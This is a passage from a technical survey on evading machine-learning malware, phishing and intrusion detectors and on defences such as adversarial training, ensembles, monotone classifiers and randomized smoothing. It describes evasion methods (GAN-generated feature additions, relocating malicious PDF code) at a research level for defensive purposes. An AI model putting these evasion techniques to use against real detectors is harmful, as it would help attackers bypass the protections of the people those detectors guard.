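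Criminals do evade learned phishing detectors. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, cites analyses of real phishing pages as evidence. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, a summary of a 2023 conference talk, mentions 11 evasion tactics that phishers use. However, these sources are not independent of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, because both of the talk's speakers co-wrote that paper and Apruzzese co-wrote the study with Yuan and Hao.

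Practitioners in an earlier survey by Grosse and others also reported some evasion attacks on working AI systems, but few security incidents overall. None of these reports shows a criminal using a GAN. The known gradient or GAN attacks on security detectors are researchers' experiments, and the phishing pages that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues closely examined contained older, simpler tricks.

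### What the lack of reports can show

The lack of reported GAN attacks is limited evidence that attackers don't use them, because such attacks are hard to recognise. A successful evasion raises no alert, so the victim may learn of it only after some other sign of trouble, or never. Investigators who recover the altered file may still be unable to tell how the attacker made it. A program that imports 20 unnecessary functions could be the work of a GAN, a simpler search or a person copying from benign software. Victims may also keep incidents private, which keeps them out of public databases.

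A rough calculation shows how much the lack of public reports can rule out. Suppose investigators have an independent 1% chance of recognising and publicly reporting each criminal GAN attack. After 20 attacks, there would be an 82% chance of no reports at all. After 100 attacks the chance would be 37%, and after 500 it would be less than 1%. On these assumptions, the lack of reports is good evidence against widespread use but almost no evidence against occasional use. If the chance of reporting each attack were only one in 10,000, even 500 attacks would probably produce no reports.

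The economic argument is a better reason to think that criminal use has been rare. If padding a file by hand or copying a familiar phishing trick works, an attacker has little reason to train a generator. This argument weakens as defenders learn to stop simple tricks, or as automated attacks become cheaper. The costs that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues described date from 2021 and 2022, and AI agents can now do much of the programming a GAN attack requires. Agents can also make simple attacks cheaper, so it is hard to predict which method attackers will prefer.

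A security team with limited time should therefore deal with known tricks before unusual ones, and find out whether outsiders can obtain verdicts from its detector. The team can also keep the original files and traffic from attacks that the detector missed. These might reveal how the attacker made an attack look benign, whereas the detector's scores would show only that it did.

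## Retraining, adversarial training and ensembles

A security team that has collected evasive files or traffic can label them malicious, add them to the training data and retrain the detector. The retrained detector usually catches those examples, but whether retraining stops the attacker depends on what the attacker does next.

### Retraining against MalGAN

Hu and Tan retrained their random forest on malware that MalGAN had altered. Its detection rate on MalGAN's output rose to 100% for both training and test programs. They then resumed training the generator against the new detector, and after one pass through the data the detection rate fell back to 0%. They alternated the two steps ten times, with the same result each time.

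The side that adapted last won completely. Suppose the generator hides malware by adding calls to function A. The retrained detector learns that A, combined with the malware's own functions, is suspicious, so the generator adds function B instead. The detector misses the new version because it was retrained on examples with A, not B. A defender who ended the experiment after retraining the detector would report a detection rate of 100%, even though the rate fell to 0% once the attacker responded. In practice, the attacker usually adapts last, because a deployed detector stays the same until its next update.

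Hu and Tan assumed that malware authors could get a copy of each new detector as soon as the vendor released it. This assumption is reasonable for an antivirus program but much less so for a NIDS. An intruder who sent 1,000 test flows a day would need about a month to collect the roughly 32,000 verdicts for one pass, and a defender who retrained every week would replace the detector several times before then. However, Hu and Tan point out that a vendor has to find and label enough altered malware before retraining, and that the malware spreads in the meantime.

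The experiment tested only a random forest and set no limit on how many functions the generator could add. The paper does not report the retrained detector's false positive rate or whether each new training set kept the examples from earlier rounds. Keeping them would leave the generator fewer old evasions to reuse. The experiment shows that retraining on a generator's latest output is not enough, but it does not show that all adversarial training must fail.

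### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training takes the attacker's reply into account while the detector is still learning. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest loss on a fixed set of examples. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest loss after an attacker has made the most damaging change available:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)}L(f_\theta(x'),y)\right].$$

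Here *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the detector with parameters θ, *x* is a training input, *y* is its correct label and *L* is the loss. The set Δ(*x*) contains *x* and every altered version of it that the defender thinks an attacker could make. For a benign input, Δ(*x*) can contain just *x*, because the sender is not trying to evade detection.

Suppose one detector gives a malicious file a score of 0.95, but an attacker can reduce this to 0.10 by altering the file. Another detector gives the same file only 0.85, but no allowed change brings the score below 0.80. Ordinary training favors the first detector because it scores the original file higher, while adversarial training favors the second because its score stays high after any allowed change. Adversarial training can therefore make a detector worse at catching unaltered attacks.

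The inner maximum is usually too hard to compute exactly, so the training algorithm runs an attack and uses the most damaging version it finds. A common choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the features in the direction that raises the loss and brings them back within set limits if they exceed them. A GAN or a reinforcement-learning agent can also search for damaging versions. If the attack fails to find a more damaging version, the detector never trains on it. A low attack success rate after training may therefore be due to either a strong detector or a weak attack.

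*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes strict adversarial training from adversarial retraining. In strict adversarial training, the defender generates new examples against the current detector throughout the process, which takes roughly eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training of a neural network. In adversarial retraining, the defender generates a batch of examples, adds it to the data and trains again. This takes less computation and suits detectors such as random forests, which have no gradient, but the batch goes out of date as soon as the detector changes. Many studies call both methods adversarial training.

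### Training on a GAN's output

A trained generator can quickly produce any number of altered attacks, which makes it a convenient source of training data. In *Threats to Adversarial Training for IDSs and Mitigation*, Chaitou, Robert and colleagues trained a GAN against a neural-network detector, using the denial-of-service records in NSL-KDD. As in IDSGAN, the generator could change only the features considered inessential to the attack. They then added the GAN's output to the training data and retrained the detector.

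To test the result, they trained 50 new GANs against the finished detector, for ten times as many passes as the defender's GAN. The attacker therefore moved last, as in Hu and Tan's experiment. GANs had eliminated more than 99% of the original detector's detections, but the new GANs eliminated only 9% on average when the added examples amounted to ten times the original dataset. The detection rate on unaltered attacks fell from 85.1% to 82.2%.

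The larger training set and the tighter limits on the generator probably both helped. But an attacker who trained 50 GANs would use the best one, so the 9% average understates the risk. The experiment also used feature vectors from an old dataset rather than traffic.

Chaitou and colleagues describe several ways a GAN's output can spoil the training data. Defenders normally label every altered attack malicious without testing it. If an alteration has made the attack harmless, the detector learns to raise false alerts. Running each altered attack to check it would prevent this, but would remove the main advantage of generating examples.

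A working attack can also have the same feature vector as a normal record, in which case no detector can label both correctly. In NSL-KDD, this could happen to 3.74% of the denial-of-service records and to none of the probing records, in which an attacker scans for weaknesses. GANs evaded the denial-of-service detector almost every time and never evaded the probing detector. Two categories are not much evidence, but the difference suggests that a generator can exploit even a small overlap between attack and normal records.

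Removing the overlapping normal records, which made up less than 1% of normal traffic, made adversarial training more effective. When the added examples were twice the size of the original dataset, adversarial training alone reduced the GANs' success by 39%, compared with 57% when the overlapping records were also removed. Making 20% to 50% of the added examples from the attacks best able to imitate normal records had a similar effect. But the removed records were genuine normal traffic, so a detector trained without them may flag similar traffic in use.

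Training a detector on one GAN's output may do little to protect it against another kind of attack. In *NAttack! Adversarial Attacks to bypass a GAN based classifier*, Piplai, Chukkapalli and Joshi (2020) trained a GAN on records of network events and used its discriminator as the detector. The discriminator learned to label both real attacks and the generator's output as malicious, and it detected about nine in ten attacks.

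Piplai and colleagues then attacked the detector with a gradient method that had full access to its parameters. The attack changed the detector's labels for 96% of 1,000 attack records, altering each feature by at most 0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1. (The study gives the limit as 0.0025, but 500 steps of 0.00005 add up to ten times that.) The success rate fell to 72% when the method could not change the most helpful feature, and to 41% when it could not change the three most helpful.

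One likely reason is that the generator learned to produce new records resembling real attacks, whereas the gradient method searched around each attack for a nearby record that the detector would let through. Piplai and colleagues did not attack a similar detector trained without a GAN, so it is unclear whether the GAN's examples gave any protection.

### Whether training examples have to be realistic

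Most generators and gradient methods produce feature vectors that may not correspond to any working attack. People may still want to train on these vectors because realistic examples can be slow to make. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' tests, an attack that altered Windows malware and ran each version to check that it still worked took 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD, a gradient method.

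Two studies compared unrealistic and realistic training examples directly. The table shows how often realistic attacks evaded each detector, in per cent.

| What the detector examined | No added training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Windows malware files (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 23.8 | 23.2 | 4.8 |
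| Reports of what a program did, up to 1,000 changes (Tsingenopoulos and colleagues) | 73.8 | 72.2 | 0 |
| The same reports, up to 2,000 changes | 80.2 | 71.8 | 1.6 |

Training on PGD examples gave complete protection for detecting botnet traffic, which comes from networks of hijacked computers, even though none of the examples obeyed the rules for valid network features. It gave almost no protection for detecting Windows malware, and using four times as many examples made no difference.

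Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by comparing the attacks' changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction in feature space and 0 when the directions are unrelated. In three collections of botnet traffic, the average similarity between PGD's changes and the realistic attack's ranged from 0.88 to 0.97. In the collection shown in the table, both attacks also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from a port normally used for encrypted web traffic. For Windows malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and the realistic changes were far larger.

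The two cases differed in other ways. The botnet detector was a neural network that trained on fresh examples throughout, whereas the malware detector was a random forest, for which Dyrmishi and colleagues made a single batch of PGD examples using a separate neural network. The "realistic" botnet attack followed rules about features, but nobody turned its output into packets.

The remaining rows of the table come from *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024), which studied a component of a commercial antivirus product. The component reads a report of what a program did while running on an isolated test machine, such as which files it opened and which commands it executed. A reinforcement-learning agent looked for additions and replacements, such as a changed file name, that would make a malicious program's report look benign. It could not remove anything,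 because that would have meant rewriting the program's source code, which the study did not cover.

The researchers altered reports rather than the programs themselves. They estimated that running every altered program would have taken about seven years, compared with 45 hours for altering the reports. To check that the allowed changes were feasible, they modified the monitoring software to make them while programs ran.

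After 15 rounds of attack and retraining, they trained a new agent from scratch and tested it on programs that had not been used in training. This is a fair test because the new agent could find weaknesses that earlier agents had missed. Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99%. However, the malware came from only three families, chosen because they show their malicious behaviour without an internet connection, so detection may have been easier than in ordinary use.

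Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that the best possible agent's success rate determines a detector's resistance to a given set of changes. The proof does not guarantee that training finds that agent, so a measured success rate of 0 is strong evidence, but not proof, that evasion is impossible.

A defender can find out which case applies with a small experiment. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that when a small number of unrealistic examples did not help, adding more did not help either. A team can therefore make a few hundred realistic attacks, train one copy of the detector on PGD's output, and check whether that copy catches more of the realistic attacks than the original detector does.

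### When the attacker has more options than the defender expected

Even realistic training examples protect only against the changes the defender included in Δ(*x*). *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of detector against attackers who could make other changes, using about 225,000 Android apps from 2021 to 2024.

REPLICANT is a reinforcement-learning agent that learns which pieces of code to copy from benign apps into malware. McFadden and colleagues compared it with an earlier attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which always copies the piece that seems to help most. They worked out in advance how each piece would change an app's features, so they did not have to build every altered app. They trained detectors against each attack for 15 rounds, adding new evasive examples each time, and then attacked the finished detectors with full access to them.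 The table shows the average attack success rate, in per cent.

| Attack used in training | Attacked by REPLICANT | Attacked by the earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| The earlier method | 62.4 | 35.6 |

Training a detector against REPLICANT protected it better than training against the earlier method, even when the earlier method was the attacker. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of REPLICANT's examples. The earlier method keeps choosing from a small group of code pieces, whereas REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns, and the researchers kept every combination that evaded the detector. A defender should therefore train on a varied set of evasive examples, even if some come from an attacker that is still learning.

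Some results were weaker than the averages. One detector trained against REPLICANT still missed 51% of the malware altered by the earlier method. Training against REPLICANT also made detectors less accurate on ordinary apps at first, reducing the average F1 score in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8. For Sec-SVM, which its designers had already hardened in another way, the score fell from 78.7 to 60.8.

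McFadden and colleagues then repeated the training with only half of the code pieces. REPLICANT evaded the detectors 8.7% of the time when it had the same half and 91.3% of the time when it had all the pieces. The detectors had mostly learned about the particular pieces used in training rather than learning to ignore irrelevant code in general, and an attacker can always copy code from another benign app.

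The same could happen in the example office network. If the defender trains the detector on flows with extra padding and longer delays, a good test result on similar flows is not evidence that the detector will catch malware that splits its messages among several connections.

### Routine retraining

Many organisations retrain their detectors regularly because normal activity and malware both change. Unlike adversarial training, this retraining does not require evasive examples. It can still disrupt an attack by moving the detector's boundary between benign and malicious inputs, as daily retraining did in elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment.

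McFadden and colleagues found that monthly updates had a much smaller effect. Each month they labelled the 400 new apps that the detector was least certain about, then retrained it. Over three years, this raised the average F1 score from 26.7 to 49.8, so the updates were worth making. But even though the attacker did not update during that time, they reduced REPLICANT's success rate only from 99.9% to 98.2% when it could see the detector's scores, and from 93.9% to 88.5% when it could see only the labels.

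The type of attack may explain the difference more than the schedule does. ElShehaby and Matrawy tested inputs altered to fool an earlier model, and a small shift in the decision boundary can make such inputs fail. REPLICANT instead learns how to alter apps. If the detector catches one version, REPLICANT adds more code and tries again, up to 20 times per app.

Another experiment by McFadden and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained REPLICANT against their own surrogate detector, then used it against targets that often differed in design, features or training period. Apps that had evaded the surrogate also evaded the target 43% of the time. When REPLICANT could apply its learned method directly to the target and receive the resulting labels, it succeeded 79% of the time. Frequent retraining is therefore more useful against evasive files made in advance than against an attacker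 who can keep testing new ones against the detector.

An attacker can also retrain. In an extreme example, MalGAN's ten rounds, the attacker needed only one training pass to undo each update to the detector. The advantage goes to whichever side updates faster, so a defender gains more from frequent retraining if outsiders cannot easily obtain the detector's verdicts. Each update also gives an attacker another chance to poison the training data.

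Routine retraining can undo adversarial training. The detectors that McFadden and colleagues had trained against REPLICANT missed only 0.1% of the fixed attacker's malware over the three years. With ordinary monthly updates, they missed 19.4%, probably because the new data contained no evasive examples to preserve what they had learned. When each update also included the output of one new round of REPLICANT, they missed only 0.6%, and their F1 score was almost as high as with ordinary updates. A team that uses adversarial training should therefore generate new evasive examples every time it retrains.

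### When ensembles help

An ensemble combines several detectors, often by majority vote. This helps if the detectors make different mistakes and most of them are usually right. Suppose each of five detectors misses 15% of altered attacks, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will miss only about 2.7% of those attacks, because at least three detectors have to miss the same one. If all five make the same mistakes, the ensemble will miss 15%, just as a single detector would.

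Majority voting misses more attacks than a single detector when each detector already misses most of them. If five detectors each independently miss 85% of altered attacks, a majority vote misses about 97%. Detectors trained on the same data and features also tend to share weaknesses, and an attacker can look for changes that fool most of them at once, as MalGAN did against a five-detector vote.

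Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, found both patterns. The study tested 15 kinds of detector on a large collection of network flow records. It used eight attacks, none of them a GAN. Six followed a neural network's gradient, and two searched using only its outputs. Alatawi designed all the altered records against this one neural network and then tested the other detectors on them.

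The ensembles gave almost no protection against the most successful attacks. PGD and a simpler gradient method evaded most individual detectors more than 80% of the time, and evaded the ensembles 98% and 95% of the time. The ensembles did help against two attacks that were relatively weak against individual detectors, limiting their evasion rates to 13% and 9%.

Alatawi then built an ensemble of decision trees and trained it on both ordinary and altered records. The average attack success rate fell to 3%. The study's summary gives the original rate as 41%, but its detailed results give 56%, which fits the detection rates it reports. Seven of the eight attacks never succeeded against the ensemble, and the other succeeded 27% of the time.

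This is a large improvement, but the conditions favoured the defender. The training and test records came from the same eight attacks on the same unprotected network, and no attack targeted the finished ensemble. A separate classifier was 97% accurate at identifying which attack had produced an altered record, so each attack left a recognisable pattern. The ensemble may have learned those patterns, which a GAN or another new attack might not produce. Alatawi also altered feature vectors without checking that they still described possible traffic. Alatawi presents the result as evidence only for the setting tested.

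Another way to combine detectors is to raise an alert if any member does. An attacker then has to fool all of them, but their false alerts add up. Five detectors that each flag 0.1% of benign traffic, with independent errors, would together flag about 0.5%. In the example network, that is about 5,000 flows a day, compared with 1,000 for a single detector.

In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026) used this rule in a two-layer defence. In the first layer, seven classifiers and a model that combines their outputs label each record. If the label is benign, an autoencoder trained on benign traffic compresses and reconstructs the record, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alert. The researchers also trained the first layer on altered records from a GAN and a gradient method.

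The system detected 87.6% of GAN-altered attacks in NSL-KDD and 91.2% in UNSW-NB15, a newer dataset. But Soltani and colleagues trained the GAN with a separate group of three classifiers and did not train another GAN against the finished system. They describe training on one attack's output and testing on the other's, but do not make clear which results they obtained this way.

The system also gained little over simpler detectors in F1 score, which takes false alerts into account. On GAN-altered data from NSL-KDD, it scored 77.2, compared with 76.3 for a nearest-neighbours detector without adversarial training. On UNSW-NB15, the nearest-neighbours detector scored higher, 82.0 to 79.8.

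The second layer may explain part of this. Its alert threshold is set so that the error exceeds it for 5% of the validation data. If those data are all benign, as the autoencoder's training data were, the second layer alone would raise about 50,000 false alerts a day in the example network.

Adversarial training and ensembles can make known attacks fail more often, provided the false positive rate stays low enough for analysts to handle. The measured attack success rates apply only to the attacks, allowed changes and levels of attacker access that the researchers tested. An attacker could do better with a new generator trained against the finished system, or with a type of change that the defender did not consider.

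## Detectors with provable resistance to some changes

Tests of a retrained detector cover only the attacks that someone has run. For certain kinds of change, however, a designer can prove that no attack will work, whether it uses a GAN, gradients or a method not yet invented. Monotone detectors provably withstand any number of additions to an input, and smoothed detectors withstand changes up to a fixed size, called the certified radius.

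### How a monotone detector works

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of a program's features and flags the program if the total is at least 1. Encrypting files has a weight of +3. A help menu, a printing function and an automatic updater, which are common in benign software, have weights of −1, −1 and −1.5. Ransomware that only encrypts files scores 3, so the detector flags it. If its author adds the three benign features, the score falls to −0.5 and the detector no longer flags the ransomware, although it still encrypts the victim's files.

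Now suppose the designer forbids negative weights during training, and the three benign features get a weight of zero. The altered ransomware still scores 3, and its author cannot lower the score by adding more features.

The second detector is monotone, which means adding or increasing a feature can never lower its score. A neural network, though more complicated, is also monotone if its weights are never negative and its other operations never turn a larger input into a smaller output. Software for training decision trees can impose an equivalent rule.

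A monotone detector that uses the same 160 features as MalGAN's targets defeats MalGAN by construction, because MalGAN only adds features. If the detector flags the original malware **m** at threshold *t*, then

$$\mathbf{m}'=\mathbf{m}\ \text{OR}\ \mathbf{o}'\ \ge\ \mathbf{m},$$

$$s(\mathbf{m}')\ \ge\ s(\mathbf{m})\ \ge\ t.$$

The detector therefore also flags every altered version. Resuming the generator's training would not help the attacker, although it beat Hu and Tan's retrained random forest every time. But malware that already scored below the threshold still gets through.

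The constraint has to hold from the features through to the verdict. Some networks have one output for "malicious" and another for "benign", and choose whichever is higher. Even if no weight is negative, an added feature can raise the benign output by more than the malicious one. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* that a supposedly protected model supplied for a malware evasion contest had this fault.

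### Features that an attacker can only increase

Monotonicity describes how a detector's score depends on the features, but an attacker changes the program. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) explains how program changes relate to monotonicity. In its notation, *P* ≤<sub>M</sub> *P*′ means that an attacker with a set of abilities *M* can turn program *P* into program *P*′. A detector is robust against those abilities if, whenever it flags *P*, it also flags every such *P*′.

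They prove in their first proposition that the detector is robust if the classifier is monotone and the attacker's changes can never lower any feature. Such changes can only raise features, which cannot lower a monotone classifier's score.

The second proposition is a converse. A designer can rewrite any robust detector as a monotone classifier on some transformed set of features. For example, the designer can use the detector's output as the only new feature, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Because the detector is robust, the attacker cannot turn a 1 into a 0, and a classifier that just repeats the feature is monotone. A designer who considers only monotone classifiers therefore excludes no robust detector in principle. However, the proposition does not provide a way to find suitable features, which is the hard part.

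Many standard features fail the first proposition's condition. The feature set of EMBER, the research detector described earlier, includes histograms that record each character's share of a program's readable text. Suppose 20 of 100 characters are slashes because the malware contains a list of web addresses. If the attacker adds 100 other characters, the share of slashes falls from 20% to 10%, even though the addresses remain. A monotone detector that treats a high share of slashes as suspicious may then lower its score. A monotone detector that used character counts instead would not, because the number of slashes would still be 20.

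Averages and rates have the same problem. In the office laptop's flow, adding a tenth packet, of 40 bytes, lowers the mean packet size from 122 bytes to 114, even though the packet count and byte total both rise.

Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER's features with 40 others, such as the number of imported functions, which they chose because an attacker without the malware's source code would find them hard to reduce. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had correctly flagged. The table gives the percentage of files that no attack disguised and the AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random benign one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

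| Detector | AUC, chosen features | Files not disguised | AUC, EMBER features | Files not disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9 | 100 | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0 | 100 | 87.4 | 71.5 |
| Boosted decision trees | 92.3 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2 | 100 | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| Random forest | 94.6 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 81.0 |

With EMBER's features, the monotone models were slightly easier to evade than the ordinary ones, because the attacks could lower the feature values. With the chosen features, no attack evaded the monotone models, but they were much worse at telling malware from benign software. Gimenez and colleagues thought the random forest with the chosen features offered the best compromise. However, its resistance has only been shown in tests, where each attack had just one minute per file.

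An attacker may also swap one function for an equivalent one, which lowers one count and raises another. The sum of the two counts stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use it. Gimenez and colleagues designed ERDALT to learn such combinations from examples of altered malware. Using EMBER's features, it had an AUC of 93.0%, and the attacks failed on 96% of files. Its guarantee holds only if the training examples include every kind of change the attacker can make, so in practice it has much the same weakness as adversarial training.

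### The price of ignoring benign evidence

A backup program may encrypt files too. If it also has a help menu, a printing function and an updater, the first detector in the example scores it −0.5 and correctly passes it. The monotone detector scores it 3 and raises a false alarm. Raising the threshold above 3 would remove the false alarm but miss the ransomware. No monotone detector can flag this ransomware and pass the backup program, because the backup program has every feature that the ransomware has.

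The loss in detection can be large. In 2018, Incer and colleagues trained monotone decision trees on features of Windows programs. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the monotonicity constraint lowered the detection rate over time by 13%, and that the resulting detector caught 62% of malware in a collection of more than 1.1 million programs.

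In Chen and colleagues' tests, the main drawback of provable resistance was more false alarms. Their detectors classified PDFs by the elements in each document's structure. A monotone detector made of 100 small decision trees had a false positive rate of 1.78%, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary neural network. At these rates, a mail system that scanned 1,000,000 benign PDFs a day would raise about 17,800 false alerts instead of 700. Some of the difference may come from using trees instead of a network.

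Monotonicity also helps when an attacker starts with a benign document and inserts malicious code. If the code's features are enough to trigger an alert, the rest of the document cannot cancel them. Chen and colleagues made 250 such PDFs, and the monotone detector caught 48.8% while the ordinary network caught none.

### MalSets

In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tried to reduce the drawbacks of monotonicity in an Android malware detector called MalSets. Like DREBIN, MalSets examines a list of strings that describe an app, such as permissions and web addresses.

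Most such detectors recognise only a fixed list of strings chosen from the training data. This is a serious limitation, because 85% of the distinct strings in Herzog and colleagues' test period had never appeared in the training year. It especially harms monotone detectors, which need some string that marks an app as malicious. With a list of 10,000 strings, 32% of malicious apps had all their recognised strings in common with some benign app. A monotone detector would have to score that benign app at least as high as the malware. Using every string reduced the share of such malicious apps to 3%.

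MalSets computes its score in four steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder turns each string into a list of numbers, so the detector can use strings it has never met.
2. A small neural network turns each list into 200 new numbers, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest value found among all the app's strings. This step is called max-pooling.
4. The detector multiplies each of these 200 values by a weight that cannot be negative, and adds up the results.

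If *S* is the app's set of strings and *h*<sub>j</sub>(*f*) is the *j*th number that step 2 produces for string *f*, the score is

$$s(S)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{200}w_j\max_{f\in S}h_j(f),\qquad w_j\ge 0,$$

where *b* is a constant. Adding a string can raise a maximum or leave it alone, so it cannot lower the score. Suppose a permission to send text messages produces a value of 5 in one position. If an attacker adds 100 benign strings whose values there are 2 or less, the maximum is still 5.

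Only the last step, the monotone head, needs constrained weights. The network in step 2 needs no such constraint because it processes each string separately, so an added string cannot change the values of the others. Constraining only the last layer of an ordinary network would not work, because added features can lower the values that reach that layer. Herzog and colleagues tried this with an older detector, and a white-box attack still evaded it every time.

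They tested MalSets on 224,965 apps from Google Play, about 10% of them malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and measured its performance over the 30 months from July 2022. Five attackers could each insert up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. They ranged from one that chose pieces at random, with no knowledge of the features, to one that used Pierazzi and colleagues' white-box attack.

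None of the five made MalSets miss an app that it had detected. The mathematics guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly checks that the software matches the design. Herzog and colleagues calculated in advance how each piece would affect the features and did not build the altered apps.

The table compares F1 scores. In the second column of scores, a white-box attacker alters the malware, but the altered apps never enter the training data. In the third, analysts also label some altered apps each month, and the detector trains on them.

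| Detector | No attack | White-box attack | Attack, with altered apps in monthly training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| MalSets without the monotone head | 48.1 | 2.3 | 36.7 |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 43.6 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| TIF (neural network) | 39.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| DREBIN | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
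| Monotone DREBIN | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.6 |

Without an attack, MalSets did better than ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison and far better than the other monotone ones, but the monotone head lowered its performance by almost ten points. That loss is worth accepting if attackers adapt and the defender rarely finds the altered apps. If analysts label altered apps every month, the version without the monotone head recovers most of its performance, and MalSets's advantage shrinks to 1.7 points. The advantage grows to about eight points if attackers keep adding code until the detector is so confident an app is benign that nobody is likely to check it.

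An F1 score of 38.4 is too low for a detector to work alone. In a batch of 10,000 apps that includes 950 malicious ones, a detector could get this score by catching 365 of them and raising 585 false alarms. Other mixes of catches and false alarms would give the same score, and Herzog and colleagues' results tables do not include false positive rates.

The guarantee does not cover removal or obfuscation. An attacker might rename a component, or encrypt a web address so that the original string no longer appears in the app. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can do this, but leave it outside their study. The guarantee also does not cover poisoning, such as adding suspicious strings to benign training apps. It also holds only if feature extraction keeps working. If added code crashed the analysis tool, strings could disappear from the list even though the attacker had removed nothing.

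### When the attacker can delete or move things

In their PDF experiments, Chen and colleagues could guarantee that monotone detectors with at least 100 trees would catch about 99% of the malicious test files after any insertion. They could guarantee detection of only 8% to 9% of the files if an attacker could delete part of one main branch of a document's structure, and of none if the attacker could delete from two branches. These are minimum figures, so the detectors may have caught more in practice.

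Chen and colleagues then attacked the monotone detectors. Their first attack worked in feature space and evaded the detectors with every malicious file by changing at most 15 features. But the resulting PDFs were no longer malicious, because the attack had deleted the harmful code. They therefore wrote another attack that moved this code to a different part of the document, where opening the file would still run it. Combined with deletions, this attack evaded the 100-tree detector with every file they tried, changing at most ten features and sometimes only one. They ran the PDFs on an isolated machine to confirm that the files still did harm.

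As a remedy, they trained a neural network to resist chosen deletions and insertions. Their method calculates the range of values each part of the network could produce under any allowed change. If even the lowest possible malice score triggers an alert, no allowed change to the file can evade the detector. Training adjusts the network to make this true for more files.

One version resisted any deletion within a single branch for 99.7% of malicious files, and any insertion within a single branch for 91.9%. Such an insertion can be as large as hundreds of pages from a benign document. The false positive rate was 0.56%, lower than for the monotone detectors. An attacker who ignored these limits could still evade the network. Attacks that mutated real PDFs and checked that they were still malicious had to change at least 159 features. An attack in feature space evaded it with about 89% of files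 by changing at most 15 features, although such changes often break the PDF. Another version also resisted insertions in every branch at once for 89% of files, with a false positive rate of 1.89%. After three weeks, the strongest attack had failed on 44% of the files.

### Monotone models for running programs

Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky developed monotone models for a different reason. *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) studies detectors that read a log of what a program does while it runs. To stop malware as early as possible, such a detector has to give a verdict before the log is complete. An ordinary model's score can rise and fall as new lines arrive, so it may call a program malicious at one moment and benign the next.

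A monotone model suits logs because they only grow. If each new line can raise the score but never lower it, malware cannot reduce its score by performing harmless actions, and a program that crosses the threshold stays above it. Chistyakov and colleagues made every stage monotone by replacing negative weights with positive ones and, as in MalSets, keeping only the maximum values when combining parts of the log.

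The training set had 2.9 million logs and the test set had 1.2 million. On complete logs, the ordinary model's AUC was 0.999998, compared with 0.9938 for the best monotone model. The ordinary model rated a random benign program as more malicious than a random malicious one about once in 500,000 comparisons, and the monotone model did so about once in 160.

The result reversed when the models had to classify the log after every line. The ordinary model's AUC fell to 0.51, hardly better than guessing, while the monotone model's did not change. The test put the ordinary model at a disadvantage, because it was trained only on complete logs and judged by its highest score at any point. Training on partial logs would not be simple, though, because malware may behave harmlessly for a long time and nobody can say from what point its log should be labeled malicious.

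In one example, ransomware crossed the detection threshold after about 350 recorded events, and stopping it then would have saved the files it had not yet reached. The paper reports tests on Kaspersky's own logs rather than use in a product, so it shows that a security company is interested in monotone models but not how they perform for customers.

### Certified radii from random deletion

A detector that uses randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote. A small change to the original input can affect only some of the copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

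*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the raw bytes of Windows programs. It makes copies of a program, deleting each byte with probability *p*, which can be as high as 99.9%. The copies do not need to run, because the detector only reads them. The detector trains on similar copies so that it learns to classify a program from a few scattered bytes.

The guarantee follows from counting the copies an attacker can affect. Suppose the attacker replaces *r* bytes. A random copy loses all *r* of them with probability *p*<sup>r</sup>, and what remains is then exactly what could have remained of the original file. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − *p*<sup>r</sup> of the votes. If a share μ of the original file's copies received the label "malicious", the altered file's share is at least

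$$\mu-(1-p^r).$$

The verdict cannot change while this is at least 1/2. Solving for *r* gives the certified radius,

$$r^*=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(3/2-\mu)}{\log p}\right\rfloor,$$

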